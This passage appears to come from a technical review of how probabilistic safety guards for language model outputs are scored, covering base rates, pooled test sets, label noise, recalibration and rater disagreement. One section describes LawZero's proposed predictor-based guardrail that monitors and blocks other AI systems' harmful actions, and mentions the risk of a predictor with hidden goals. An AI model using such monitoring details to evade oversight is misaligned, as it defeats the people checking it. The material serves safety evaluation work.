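An absolute scale measures error in a way that doesn't depend on which rival the evaluator picked. The noise calculation already gives one, the distance from the floor, which is the lowest expected score that chance allows. With exact risks as targets the floor is zero, with single labels it is the average of p(1 − p), and with sixteen samples it is a sixteenth of that. An evaluator who knows both the floor and a baseline can work out how much of the possible improvement an estimator has achieved:

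(baseline − score) / (baseline − floor)

In the earlier example where half of all prompts have a 5% risk and half have 35%, the floor is 0.1375 and always predicting 20% scores 0.16. An estimator that scores 0.145 has a skill of only 0.09, but it achieves two thirds of the possible improvement over always predicting 20%. However, measuring the floor requires many samples per prompt. The floor also applies only to estimators that use the prompt alone, since the first ten tokens of a response may reveal a risk that the prompt doesn't.

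An evaluator can put the log score on an absolute scale by dividing it by ln 2, which gives bits per output. An estimator that always states 50% scores exactly one bit. In Lek and colleagues' comparison of 13 guards, Llama Guard 4 had an average log score of 1.69, or 2.4 bits, while their own guard had 0.33, or just under half a bit. Each one-bit reduction means that the estimator gave the correct labels twice the probability, on a geometric average.

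For small risks, the ratio between the estimated and true risk is often easier to interpret than the difference. An estimate that is nine percentage points too high puts a 50% risk at 59%, about 1.2 times the true value, but it puts a 1% risk at 10%, ten times the true value. ProbGuard's Brier score doesn't show how its errors are distributed between high and low risks. An operator who plans to add up the estimates or act on small ones needs to know the ratio for each range of risk.

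### One threshold and a million outputs

The most practical absolute scale is expected loss at a stated threshold. Suppose an operator considers a missed unsafe output as bad as 99 false alarms, and so should flag any output with a risk above 1%. Of a million outputs, 900,000 have a true risk of 0.1%, 90,000 have a risk of 2%, and 10,000 have a risk of 50%, so about 7,700 will be unsafe. The operator has an old estimator and two possible replacements, and all three correctly assign the first group a risk of 0.1%.

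| | Old | Replacement A | Replacement B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate for the 2% group | 0.5% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Estimate for the 50% group | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Mean squared error against true risk | 0.00162 | 0.00012 | 0.00160 |
| Reduction in that error | – | 93% | 1% |
| Unsafe outputs let through | 2,700 | 2,700 | 900 |
| Total cost, in false alarms | 272,300 | 272,300 | 182,300 |
| Predicted number of unsafe outputs | 2,350 | 5,350 | 3,700 |

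The percentage by which a replacement reduces the error doesn't show how useful it is for making decisions or predicting the total. Replacement A has a 93% lower error but changes no decisions. It raises the estimate for the riskiest group from 10% to 40%, but the operator was already flagging those outputs. Replacement B barely reduces the error, yet it cuts the cost by a third because it moves 90,000 outputs to the correct side of the threshold. A is better for predicting the total, although it still misses almost a third of the unsafe outputs.

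Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, found a similar gap between the size of probability errors and their effect on decisions in a simulation. They used a language model to predict whether a robot arm's push would cause a hazard, such as dropping the object, and rejected pushes whose predicted risk was above a threshold. Further training on comparisons between possible outcomes shifted 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that never occurred in the simulated cases. With the threshold unchanged, the average loss was equivalent to about three successful pushes per hundred decisions, relative to a model that had learned from the same comparisons without the distortion. When they excluded physically impossible outcomes, about 29 points of probability were still misplaced,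 but the average loss fell below one push per hundred.

Counting wrong actions and human reviews can also show that an improved estimator is still not worth using. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) does this for classifiers that can act without human review on a task unrelated to safety, treating a wrong action as equal to ten reviews. At the threshold calculated from this ratio, a well-calibrated classifier's total was equivalent to 0.25 reviews per item. Another classifier's total was 0.99, about the same as having a person review everything. Temperature scaling reduced that by 20%, to 0.79, which is still about three times the first classifier's total.

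The obvious difficulty is that expected cost requires the operator to know the costs and how common unsafe outputs are. Hu writes the cost per item as

R = (1 − π) · FA + π · λ · Miss

where π is the share of harmful items, FA is the share of benign items flagged, Miss is the share of harmful items missed, and λ is the cost of a miss in false alarms. With the false-alarm and miss rates from Hu's comparison of guards, Llama Guard 3 costs less than WildGuard when 1% of items are harmful, unless a miss is worse than 33 false alarms. If 10% are harmful, WildGuard becomes cheaper once a miss is worse than three.

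### LawZero's guardrail

In some proposed uses, the estimate would determine what an AI system may do. LawZero, a nonprofit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio, wants to build a "Scientist AI" that predicts events without having goals of its own. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes using this predictor to block harmful actions by other AI systems. The target event here is a real-world harm that the designers have specified, not a judge's label on a text.

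Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, define the rule for the predictor's own answers. The guardrail compares the odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the odds if it withholds the answer:

Δ = ln(odds if released) − ln(odds if withheld)

Δ measures how much releasing an answer raises the log-odds of harm compared with withholding it, and the answer is withheld when Δ reaches a threshold α. Doubling the odds gives a Δ of 0.69, whether the risk rises from one in a million to two in a million or from 10% to about 18%. When the risks are small, a predictor that makes both estimates ten times too high still gets Δ approximately right, because the errors cancel. A predictor that underestimates only the risk of releasing the answer makes Δ too low, so an answer that should be withheld may be released.

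A low α on each answer isn't enough, because small increases can accumulate. Suppose each answer raises the log-odds of harm by 0.001, well below a threshold of 0.01. If the effects add up over 10,000 answers, the log-odds rise by 10, and a risk of one in a million becomes about 2%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit for the whole deployment, and say each concrete design must still establish how the two limits are connected. To detect the increase from a single answer, the predictor would have to distinguish a risk of 1.000 in a million from 1.001 in a million. An error of that size adds 10⁻¹⁸ to the Brier score.

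Bengio and colleagues also call for a safety margin based on the size of the predictor's errors. If an estimate can be wrong by up to three percentage points, a system that must keep a risk below 10% should accept only estimates below 7%. If it can be wrong by nine points, the estimate has to be below 1%. A designer who knows only that one predictor has 80% less error than another can't work out which margin to use. Knowing ProbGuard's typical error of nine points isn't enough either, because some errors will be larger.

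LawZero's safety argument is about the danger that training produces a predictor with hidden goals. LawZero says the argument doesn't cover "one-off honest mistakes", so these errors still need to be measured.

### When a relative score is enough

Relative scores are still useful because they require little information. A public benchmark serves operators for whom errors have different consequences, and most evaluators can't sample hundreds of continuations per prompt to find the floor. A developer choosing between two estimators without a particular threshold in mind can reasonably compare their proper scores on the same cases. Noise in the targets doesn't bias that choice, since Yang and colleagues show that correcting for it subtracts the same amount from every estimator's score.

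Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, argue that raw log scores are hard to interpret and recommend dividing them by the base rate's score, as the log skill score does. They suggest doing the same for expected cost, using the fixed decision with the lowest cost as the baseline. In the example with a million outputs, that decision is to flag nothing, which has a cost of 762,300. The cost is 36% of that with the old estimator or replacement A, and 24% with replacement B. These percentages are informative because anyone can flag nothing, whereas a rival guard may be bad for reasons unrelated to the task.

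ProbGuard's result does show that, for these models and prompts, it predicts CalibEval's verdicts on future text far better than 13 existing tools do without recalibration. An operator who would otherwise use one of those tools for that purpose has good reason to prefer ProbGuard. To show how much of the lead comes from ProbGuard's design, Huang and colleagues would need to publish the average target in each setting, the score of a constant fitted to the training data, and the competitors' scores after recalibration on that same data.

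## How much do results depend on the test set?

In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, the guard model Qwen3Guard-Stream had a Brier score of 0.0101 on one combination of language model and prompt collection and 0.3162 on another. Several features of a test set can change the score of the same estimator this much, and they require different corrections.

### When only the base rate changes

Test sets differ widely in how many of their cases are unsafe. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026), a Microsoft study, tested guards on 13 public datasets. Two, AdvBench and HarmBench, contain only harmful requests, and another, OpenOrca, contains only harmless ones. Most operators' traffic is probably much closer to OpenOrca.

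Suppose an estimator is calibrated on a set in which half the outputs are unsafe, and an operator uses it on traffic in which 1% are. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an output with a particular score is unsafe. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds of unsafe, given the score = [ P(score | unsafe) / P(score | safe) ] × overall odds of unsafe

In the half-unsafe set, the overall odds that an output is unsafe are 1. Nine out of ten outputs with a score of 0.9 are unsafe, so their odds are 9, and an unsafe output must be nine times as likely as a safe one to get that score. In the operator's traffic, the overall odds are 1/99, so the odds for an output with a score of 0.9 are 9/99, or 1/11. That is a probability of 1/12, or about 0.08.

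Counting outputs gives the same answer. Suppose 18% of unsafe outputs and 2% of safe ones get a score of 0.9. Among 10,000 outputs from the operator's traffic, 100 are unsafe and 9,900 are safe, so 18 unsafe outputs and 198 safe ones get that score. Of those 216 outputs, 8.3% are unsafe.

This calculation assumes that only the base rate has changed. The share of unsafe outputs that get each score must be the same in the traffic as in the test set, and the same must hold for safe outputs. The assumption fails if, for example, the safe outputs were mostly borderline medical advice in the test set but are mostly emails and recipes in the traffic.

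When the assumption holds, the correction just subtracts the same amount from the log odds of every estimate, here ln 99, or about 4.6. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the same correction for fast classifiers whose traffic changes after training. An operator who wants to flag outputs with a risk above 10% could instead leave the scores unchanged and raise the threshold to 0.917.

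The table shows results for an estimator that gives only two scores, 0.9 and 0.1. It is calibrated on the half-unsafe set, where it gives 0.9 to 90% of unsafe outputs and 10% of safe ones.

| | 50% unsafe | 1% unsafe | 1% unsafe, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.0092 |
| Score of the base-rate baseline | 0.25 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| Brier skill score | 0.64 | −8.1 | 0.07 |
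| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Predicted unsafe outputs per million | 500,000 | 186,400 | 10,000 |

AUROC stays the same because it doesn't depend on the proportion of unsafe outputs. The skill score goes from very good to very bad, and the correction raises it only to 0.07. The corrected estimator can still be useful, because an operator who reviewed the 11% of traffic with the higher score would find 90% of the unsafe outputs.

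Measures based on verdicts can depend on the base rate too. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) shows that always answering "unsafe" gives an F1 score of 2π/(1 + π), where π is the base rate. On R-Judge, a benchmark of records of AI agents at work, π is 0.527, so the constant answer scores 0.690. Five real models scored between 0.30 and 0.57. At a base rate of 1%, the constant answer would score 0.02.

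### Skill that comes from pooling

Suppose an evaluator joins two equally large sets, one with 2% unsafe outputs and one with 60%. An estimator that identifies only which set an output came from predicts 2% for every output in the first and 60% for every output in the second. Its Brier score is the average of 0.0196 and 0.24, which is 0.1298. The base rate of the joined set is 31%, so the usual baseline scores 0.31 × 0.69 = 0.2139. The estimator's skill is therefore 0.39 on the joined set but zero within each original set. AUROC has the same problem, at 0.84 on the joined set and 0.5 within each original set.

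Hamill and Juras demonstrated this by simulating 40,000 days of temperatures on two imaginary islands. They drew each island's forecasts at random from its usual climate, so the forecasts had no skill. As they moved the islands' average temperatures apart, the pooled Brier skill score and a skill score based on AUROC both rose. When the averages are two standard deviations apart, the temperature is above zero on 84% of days on one island and 16% on the other, and the pooled Brier skill score is about 0.46.

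They found a similar effect in 25 winters of real rainfall forecasts for the United States. A common score for yes-or-no forecasts was about 0.415 when they pooled the whole country, but about 0.28 when they grouped places with similar rainfall frequencies, scored each group, and averaged the results.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) examines classifiers trained on 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts, and reports that a classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. Many such datasets are entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so an estimator that had learned each dataset's typical style could score well on the pooled data without recognising harm.

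### Easy and hard cases

A test set's mix of easy and hard cases also affects which estimator scores better. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) gives an example with 50 questions about events that happen half the time and 50 about events that happen 5% of the time. One forecaster predicts the rare events perfectly and always gives 50% for the others. The second always gives 5% for the rare events but does modestly better on the others, lowering the Brier score on those questions from 0.25 to 0.15.

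| | Perfect on rare events | Better on coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, rare events | 0 | 0.0475 |
| Brier score, coin flips | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Brier score, all questions | 0.125 | 0.099 |
| Average of the two skill scores | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The second forecaster has the better Brier score, although the first forecaster's achievement is far more impressive. Averaging the skill scores from the two halves puts the first forecaster ahead. If the second forecaster's estimates on the coin-flip questions are all 18% or 82% and are calibrated, the two log scores are almost equal, at 0.347 for the first forecaster and 0.338 for the second.

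Paleka and colleagues add that skill on very rare events can never make up for failing to tell events with a 40% chance from events with a 60% chance. That is true only if "very rare" means a base rate of about 1% or less. Telling 40% from 60% improves the Brier score by 0.01 per question compared with always giving 50%. Perfectly predicting events with a 5% base rate improves it by 0.0475 compared with always giving 5%.

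Easy cases can also make a mediocre estimator look good. For example, suppose an estimator has a Brier score of 0.20 and an AUROC of 0.70 on 100 borderline responses, half of them unsafe. If 900 plainly harmless responses are added and the estimator gives each a probability near zero, the Brier score falls to 0.02, the AUROC rises to 0.98, and the Brier skill score rises from 0.20 to 0.58. These new scores fairly describe how the estimator will do on an operator's traffic if that traffic has the same mix. But the borderline responses are the ones that need an estimator, and the new scores are a poor guide for choosing one to handle them.

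### Sets chosen by outcome

Developers often want to know how a guard does on the cases that matter most, so they collect outputs that turned out to be harmful and score the guard on those. This is a poor test of probability estimates because it rewards overestimating the risk. An estimator that gives every output a 100% chance of being unsafe gets a perfect Brier score of 0, while a well-calibrated estimate of 30% gets a penalty of 0.49.

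*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) points out that the public judges forecasters in this way. Six Italian scientists had not warned the public about the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. A court convicted them of manslaughter in 2012, and the country's Supreme Court acquitted them three years later. If people evaluate forecasts only after disasters, Lerch and colleagues write, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy".

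They show this with a simulation in which one forecaster makes the best possible prediction of a quantity and another deliberately always adds 2.5 to that prediction. Over 10,000 cases, the mean squared error is 0.67 for the first forecaster and 6.96 for the second. On the largest 5% of outcomes, the errors are 2.12 and 1.61, so the second forecaster scores better.

The same thing can happen with test sets built from successful attacks. Suppose a team tries 10,000 attack prompts on a model, each with a 5% chance of getting an unsafe response, and keeps the 500 that worked. It then adds 500 harmless prompts. One estimator gives every attack its true risk of 5%, another gives every attack 95%, and both give the harmless prompts a probability of zero.

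| Brier score on | Honest estimator (5%) | Alarmist estimator (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| The 500 successes and 500 harmless prompts | 0.451 | 0.001 |
| All 10,000 attacks | 0.0475 | 0.858 |

Adding harmless prompts doesn't help, because only the 9,500 failed attacks would reveal the exaggeration. If the team had instead kept 500 of the failures at random and recorded how many it discarded, an evaluator could count each one 19 times and recover the correct scores.

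*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guard in commercial use and tests it on six new threats. The test sets come from real traffic, and the developers added a few benign cases where the traffic did not supply enough. Such a set can show how many of the new threats a guard catches at its threshold, because that depends only on the harmful cases. It is not suitable for checking probabilities, because the share of benign cases depends partly on what the developers added. Choosing only cases that the current guard missed would be worse, since that guard would catch none of them and almost any replacement would look like an improvement.

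An evaluator can safely select cases using something known before the outcome. For example, they can score every response to a question about weapons or, as Lerch and colleagues suggest, group cases by the forecast. To emphasise dangerous cases, Lerch and colleagues recommend weighted scoring rules that remain proper. For a yes-or-no event, such a rule can put more weight on low thresholds, as the Itakura–Saito loss does.

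### New kinds of prompt

So far, only the mix of cases has changed, and the estimator has behaved the same way on each kind. But the estimator itself may get worse on prompts unlike those in its training data. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes three ways this can happen. The estimator may stop ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones. It may still rank them correctly but give probabilities that no longer match how often unsafe outputs occur. Or the ranking and the probabilities may both stay accurate while a threshold chosen on the old data no longer suits the new data.

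Ranking gets worse on datasets left out of training, though by very different amounts. The usual way to test a classifier is to mix all the datasets, train on some of the prompts and test on the rest. *When Benchmarks Lie* compares this with leaving out one dataset at a time and testing on it. For classifiers that use the activations of four language models, the usual method gave a pooled AUROC 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points higher. On single datasets, the difference in accuracy ranged from 1 to 25 points.

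Some reported drops are larger but harder to interpret. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that one commercial detector had a perfect F1 score on a test set that overlapped with public data and an F1 score of zero on 200 prompts it had not seen. A score of zero means that the detector flagged none of the harmful prompts at its threshold. It may have ranked the prompts badly, or it may only have needed a lower threshold. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found that ten guards were 6.5 to 57.2 percentage points less accurate on newly written prompts than on published ones. However, 93% of the new prompts were harmful, so a different base rate may explain part of the drop.

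CorrectGuard is more useful here because it scores probabilities. Faulkner and colleagues trained models to estimate the probability that a guard's verdict was right, and tested each on a dataset left out of its training. The three guards were right 58% to 69% of the time on average. The best estimator that gave probabilities, a fine-tuned version of the language model Phi-4, separated right verdicts from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.78 depending on the guard. But its probabilities were typically more than 20 percentage points off within a dataset, with an ECE between 0.21 and 0.23. For one guard, verdicts in the top fifth of the estimator's scores were right about 37 percentage points more often than those in the bottom fifth. Faulkner and colleagues recommend using such estimators to rank verdicts and advise against reading the probabilities as a guard's accuracy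 in use.

Even a sensibly chosen threshold can fail. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* tests a rule that sets the threshold from harmless prompts alone, so that a fixed share of them raise false alarms. When the harmless prompts changed, the rule's recall on a set of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) fell to 0.03. Even the best threshold for the new data would have given a recall of only 0.25.

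The test set may also affect the judge that supplies the labels. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) changed only the style of the outputs in a dataset, and the share of harmful outputs that a judge missed rose by up to 24 percentage points. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked judges against human labels and found that judges validated on one model's outputs did worse on other models' outputs. An estimator's score can therefore change between test sets because the judge applies a different standard in practice.

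### Separate scores and reweighting

The simplest remedy for pooling is to report each dataset separately, with its base rate and the score of a baseline that uses that rate. Hamill and Juras also recommend scoring the local base rates as if they were an estimator's output and checking that their skill is zero, which takes minutes.

An estimator's overall skill depends on how the evaluator combines the results from separate sets. Suppose an estimator has a skill of 0.5 on the earlier set with 2% unsafe outputs and zero on the set with 60%. The average skill is 0.25. If the evaluator instead calculates one skill score from the average raw score and the average baseline score, the result is only 0.04, because the second set has twelve times the uncertainty. If the two skills are swapped, the average is still 0.25, but the second method gives 0.46. Hamill and Juras favour averaging the skills,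 which gives the sets equal weight but brings back the problems of instability and hedging when the sets are small. A set with only harmful or only harmless cases has no usable skill score or AUROC.

An average over public datasets is also a poor guide for an operator whose traffic resembles none of them. Reweighting is meant to fix this by making each kind of test case count according to its share of the expected traffic. To apply results from a half-unsafe set to traffic that is 1% unsafe, the evaluator gives each unsafe case a weight of 0.02 and each safe case a weight of 1.98. A single bad false alarm then affects the result as much as 99 equally bad misses, so the estimate's accuracy depends heavily on whether the safe test cases resemble the safe traffic.

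A more elaborate form of reweighting trains a classifier to tell test cases from traffic by their text, then gives more weight to test cases that look like traffic. In theory this recovers the right score if similar texts carry the same risk in both places and every kind of text in the traffic also occurs in the test set. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested the method on ordinary datasets from eight domains, including mathematics, summaries and computer code, with eight small language models estimating the probability that answers were correct. The classifier could tell most pairs of domains apart perfectly, so the second condition failed and there was no overlap to reweight. In an artificial test with overlap, the same method lowered the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256.

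### Recalibrating on local data

Afrin and Shihab also compared ways to correct the probabilities. They fitted each correction on one domain and tested it on another, for 448 combinations of model and domains. The table includes Platt scaling, which multiplies the log odds by one constant and adds another. The models were judging correctness, not safety, but safety judgments have the same problem.

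| Correction | Average change in Brier score | Share of cases made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling from another domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| The same, with reweighting | −0.052 | 34% |
| The same, with a base-rate correction | +0.023 | 49% |
| Temperature scaling from another domain | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling from all other domains | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature scaling from 16 local labels | −0.171 | 9% |

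The base-rate correction is the log-odds shift described above, with the new base rate estimated from unlabelled scores. It helped in an artificial test where only the base rate had changed. But it made the estimates worse between real domains, which suggests that the domains differ in more than their base rates.

Correction with sixteen local labels gave the best result, lowering the average Brier score from 0.414 to 0.243. That is only slightly better than the 0.25 that always answering 50% would have scored, so much of the gain probably came from pulling very confident estimates towards the middle. Temperature scaling fitted on all the other domains was nearly as good on average.

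Local labels are still hard to replace. Afrin and Shihab prove that no method can guarantee calibration from unlabelled traffic alone. Two streams of outputs could look identical even though 25% of one and 75% of the other are unsafe. Any method must give the same probability for both, so it would be off by at least 25 percentage points on one of them.

How many labels an operator needs depends on how rare unsafe outputs are. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* cites work by Li and Yang in which 50 local examples recovered most of the lost calibration. But if 1% of outputs are unsafe, a random sample of 50 contains no unsafe output 61% of the time, and a sample of 16 contains none 85% of the time. The operator can label more of the high-scoring outputs and weight the results accordingly. This finds more unsafe cases but leaves the low-scoring outputs almost unchecked. Faulkner and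 colleagues note that privacy commitments may forbid people to read the traffic, so some operators can't label anything.

An operator who recalibrates should also check the resulting decisions. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, the models accepted an answer when their confidence was at least 50% and otherwise abstained, with each abstention counted as half an error. Platt scaling fitted on the other domains pushed many scores below 50%, so the share of answers accepted fell from 74% to 37%. The average loss rose from 0.507 to 0.728.

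### Calibration within topics

An estimator can be calibrated on an operator's traffic as a whole but badly wrong about individual topics. For example, it might understate the risk of responses about drugs and overstate it for responses about violence. If the traffic then shifts towards drugs, the errors no longer cancel. Multicalibration is a method for reducing such errors by requiring the probabilities to match the observed frequencies within each of a specified set of groups, which may overlap.

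A common algorithm searches all combinations of a group and a stated probability, such as outputs about drugs that were given 30%, for the one where a correction would lower the Brier score most. It replaces the stated probability there with the observed frequency of unsafe outputs, and repeats until the remaining errors are small. If 5% of all outputs are about drugs and were given 30%, and 70% of those are unsafe, changing 30% to 70% lowers the Brier score on the fitting data by 0.05 × (0.7 − 0.3)² = 0.008.

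Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, tried this on BeaverTails, a collection of responses people had labelled as safe or unsafe. The language model Qwen3 8B reasoned about each response, and the probability it gave to the answer "True" or "False" was the initial estimate. The researchers corrected these estimates within topics, and then within both topics and groups based on the model's written reasoning, such as whether it described a concrete way the response could cause harm. They tested the results on 4,680 examples.

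| Correction | Brier score | Average squared error within topics | Squared error in the worst topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.166 | 0.047 | 0.552 |
| Topics | 0.107 | 0.011 | 0.068 |
| Topics and reasoning | 0.102 | 0.010 | 0.106 |

In the worst topic, the uncorrected estimates were typically off by 74 percentage points, which the average over topics would not have shown. Correcting within topics reduced this error to about 26 points. Adding the reasoning groups improved the Brier score slightly but raised the worst topic's error to about 33 points, although that increase could be due to chance.

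The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from using topics, because it didn't test ordinary recalibration on all responses together. Fedorova and colleagues did test ordinary recalibration, in four tests on factual questions, and it achieved 78% to 91% of the improvement in Brier score that topic corrections did. The main reason to calibrate within topics is therefore to avoid large errors in particular topics.

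Grouping answers by how the model reasoned can reveal calibration errors that grouping them by topic hides. On computer security questions, topic-corrected estimates between 70% and 80% were close to the actual accuracy overall, averaging 76.1% when 74.7% of the answers were correct. But only 50.0% were correct when the model had seriously considered several answers, compared with 90.6% of the rest.

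Topic corrections may not work on a new dataset. Fedorova and colleagues fitted them on PopQA, a set of factual questions, and applied them to MMLU, a set of exam questions. The Brier score on MMLU was 0.432, far worse than the 0.233 of the uncorrected estimates. Corrections fitted on MMLU itself scored 0.127. When the PopQA corrections also used reasoning groups, the score on MMLU improved to 0.269, probably because signs of doubt in a model's reasoning mean much the same thing on both sets.

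Multicalibration therefore requires more local labels. An operator whose traffic is 1% unsafe in every topic would have to label about 60,000 randomly chosen responses to get twenty unsafe examples in each of thirty equally common topics.

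## How far do label errors and small samples limit a comparison?

The labels in a test set often come from a hurried annotator or a cheaper model standing in for the judge whose verdict the estimator should predict. Suppose these labels are wrong at random in a share e of cases. An output with a probability p of being unsafe can get the label "unsafe" in two ways. Either it is unsafe and the label is right, or it is safe and the label is wrong:

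p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = p(1 − 2e) + e

This estimate has the lowest expected penalty under a proper scoring rule because the evaluator sees only the labels. With p = 0.001 and e = 0.02, it is 0.021, twenty-one times the true risk. The table compares it with an honest estimate.

| Expected score | Estimate of 0.001 | Estimate of 0.021 |
|---|---|---|
| Log score, correct labels | 0.008 | 0.025 |
| Log score, 2% wrong | 0.146 | 0.102 |
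| Brier score, correct labels | 0.0010 | 0.0014 |
| Brier score, 2% wrong | 0.0209 | 0.0205 |

Wrong labels can also reverse a comparison between two bad estimates. For the same true risk of 0.001, the estimator Low (0.0001) had better Brier and log scores than High (0.01) when the labels were correct. If 2% of labels are wrong, the expected share of outputs labeled unsafe rises to about 0.021. High then scores better than Low under every strictly proper rule, because both estimates are below 0.021 and High is closer to it.

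An evaluator who knows e can solve the formula for p, but estimating a small p requires knowing e very precisely. If 2.1% of outputs are labeled "unsafe", the true rate is about 0.10% when e is 2.0% and about 0.21% when e is 1.9%.

Paleka and colleagues work out a related case for the log score. They assume that true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that a cautious forecaster "clamps" every estimate to the range from t to 1 − t. The best t is 2e/(1 + 2e), or 3.8% when e is 2%. The estimates raised to t have true probabilities between 0 and t, which average t/2. By the formula above, their labels are "unsafe" with an average probability of (t/2)(1 − 2e) + e, and setting this equal to t gives the best t.

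In their example, clamping improves the log score by only 0.0008, because few cases are near 0 or 1. If every case had a true risk of 0.001, the same clamp would improve the score by 0.039. Paleka and colleagues conclude that label noise stops scoring rules from being strictly proper. However, the rules are still strictly proper for predicting a different event, that the recorded label will be "unsafe".

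When unsafe outputs are rare, a second person can correct most of the label errors by checking only the outputs labeled "unsafe". If 1,000 outputs each have a risk of 0.001 and the first person errs 2% of the time, about 21 outputs get that label, and 20 of those labels are wrong. If the second person also errs 2% of the time, independently of the first, the share of outputs that both call unsafe is about 0.0014, much closer to the true 0.001. The check doesn't help if both people misread the policy in the same way.

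### Judges against a dataset's labels

Real judges rarely make both kinds of error equally often. Huang and colleagues compared the labels from four automated judges with those in the PKU dataset before choosing one judge to produce ProbGuard's targets.

| Judge | Accuracy | Unsafe responses caught | Safe responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.737 | 96.4% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.791 | 99.6% | 41.4% |
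| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.801 | 99.4% | 39.2% |
| CalibEval (their own) | 0.943 | 94.4% | 5.8% |

The accuracies imply that half of the responses were unsafe. If a judge wrongly flags a fraction a of safe responses and misses a fraction m of unsafe ones, a prompt with a true risk p of an unsafe response gets an "unsafe" label with probability p(1 − m − a) + a. For a true risk of 0.001, that probability is 0.059 with CalibEval as the judge and 0.41 with GPT-5. These error rates come from the PKU responses and are probably far lower on plain refusals. But any errors the judge does make carry over into a Monte Carlo target, and sampling more continuations doesn't remove them.

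GPT-5 flagged almost all the responses labeled unsafe in PKU, but also two fifths of those labeled safe, which looks more like a stricter policy than carelessness. Some of PKU's labels may also be wrong, so the table doesn't show that GPT-5 is a bad judge. Huang and colleagues don't state what they trained CalibEval on, so its higher accuracy could partly come from training on labels of the same kind.

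*RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) found only moderate agreement among automated judges, with pairwise Cohen's kappa between 0.47 and 0.66. The judges gave different rates of unsafe outputs, but the trends were mostly the same when averaged over many samples. Their labels are therefore probably more reliable for comparing the safety of two language models than for checking whether a predicted 10% chance of an unsafe output matches the actual rate.

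### How much people disagree

Human labels have the same problem, to very different degrees. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), two annotators used a written rubric to label responses to harmful requests as safe or unsafe, without knowing which model wrote them. They agreed on 182 of 183 labels, a kappa of 0.963. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test of harms related to disability, kappa averaged only 0.31.

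Two people can agree on most labels and still find very different rates of harmful responses. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), two people labeled the same 1,050 responses and agreed on 92.6% of them, but one marked 161 (15.3%) as harmful and the other marked 103 (9.8%). An estimator that always stated 10% would be well calibrated against the second person's labels but would understate the risk by about a third against the first person's.

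Throwing out the disputed cases doesn't solve this. In *DisaBench*, the annotators disagreed on 143 of 525 cases, and the harm rate among the rest was 17.5%. A fifth person then ruled on the disputed cases and found 57 of them harmful, which raised the overall rate to 23.6%. The agreed cases alone would have been an easier test set for an estimator, with a lower base rate.

### Is disagreement an error?

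Some label errors come from raters misreading their instructions. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, fitted simple rules to the labels of individual raters in DICES, a set of 350 conversations with 123 raters each. Some raters had marked conversations unsafe because the user was abusive, although their task was to judge only the model's reply. An estimator that predicted those labels well would partly be predicting these errors.

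Better instructions and more careful labelling can remove some disagreement. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) compared three people with three language models that worked from detailed definitions. On conversations about non-violent crime, the people were not unanimous in 301 cases per 1,000, compared with 84 for the models, though models can also agree because they make the same mistake. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people relabelled prompts that a strong guard model had got wrong. Their agreement (kappa) was only 0.55, but a classifier trained on the new labels had an average F1 score of 0.811, compared with 0.800 for the old labels.

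The opposing view is that much disagreement reflects real differences in standards, which more labelling won't remove. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 responses about mental health after a 90-minute training session. Only about 27% of the variation in ratings came from differences between responses. One of the eight scales covered whether the response was clear about the AI's limits. Of the responses that the first psychiatrist rated 4 out of 5 on this scale, the third rated 96% a 2. The third explained in an interview that only responses that reminded users they were talking to an AI deserved a high grade. This standard is consistent, and averaging the 4 and the 2 gives a 3, which matches neither psychiatrist's view.

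*PluriHarms* (2026) also suggests that disagreement among raters carries information. When 100 people rated 150 prompts, traits such as education and past experience of toxic content helped explain who disagreed about what. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) traces this view of disagreement back to work by Aroyo and Welty in 2015.

When raters disagree about whether a response is unsafe, the correct probability depends largely on how the target event is defined. Suppose 40% of a large pool of raters would call a response unsafe. The probability is then 40% that one randomly chosen rater will call it unsafe, 35% that a majority of three will, and about 1% that a majority of 123 will. Each figure is correct for its own event, so an estimator trained on one event will look miscalibrated when tested on another.

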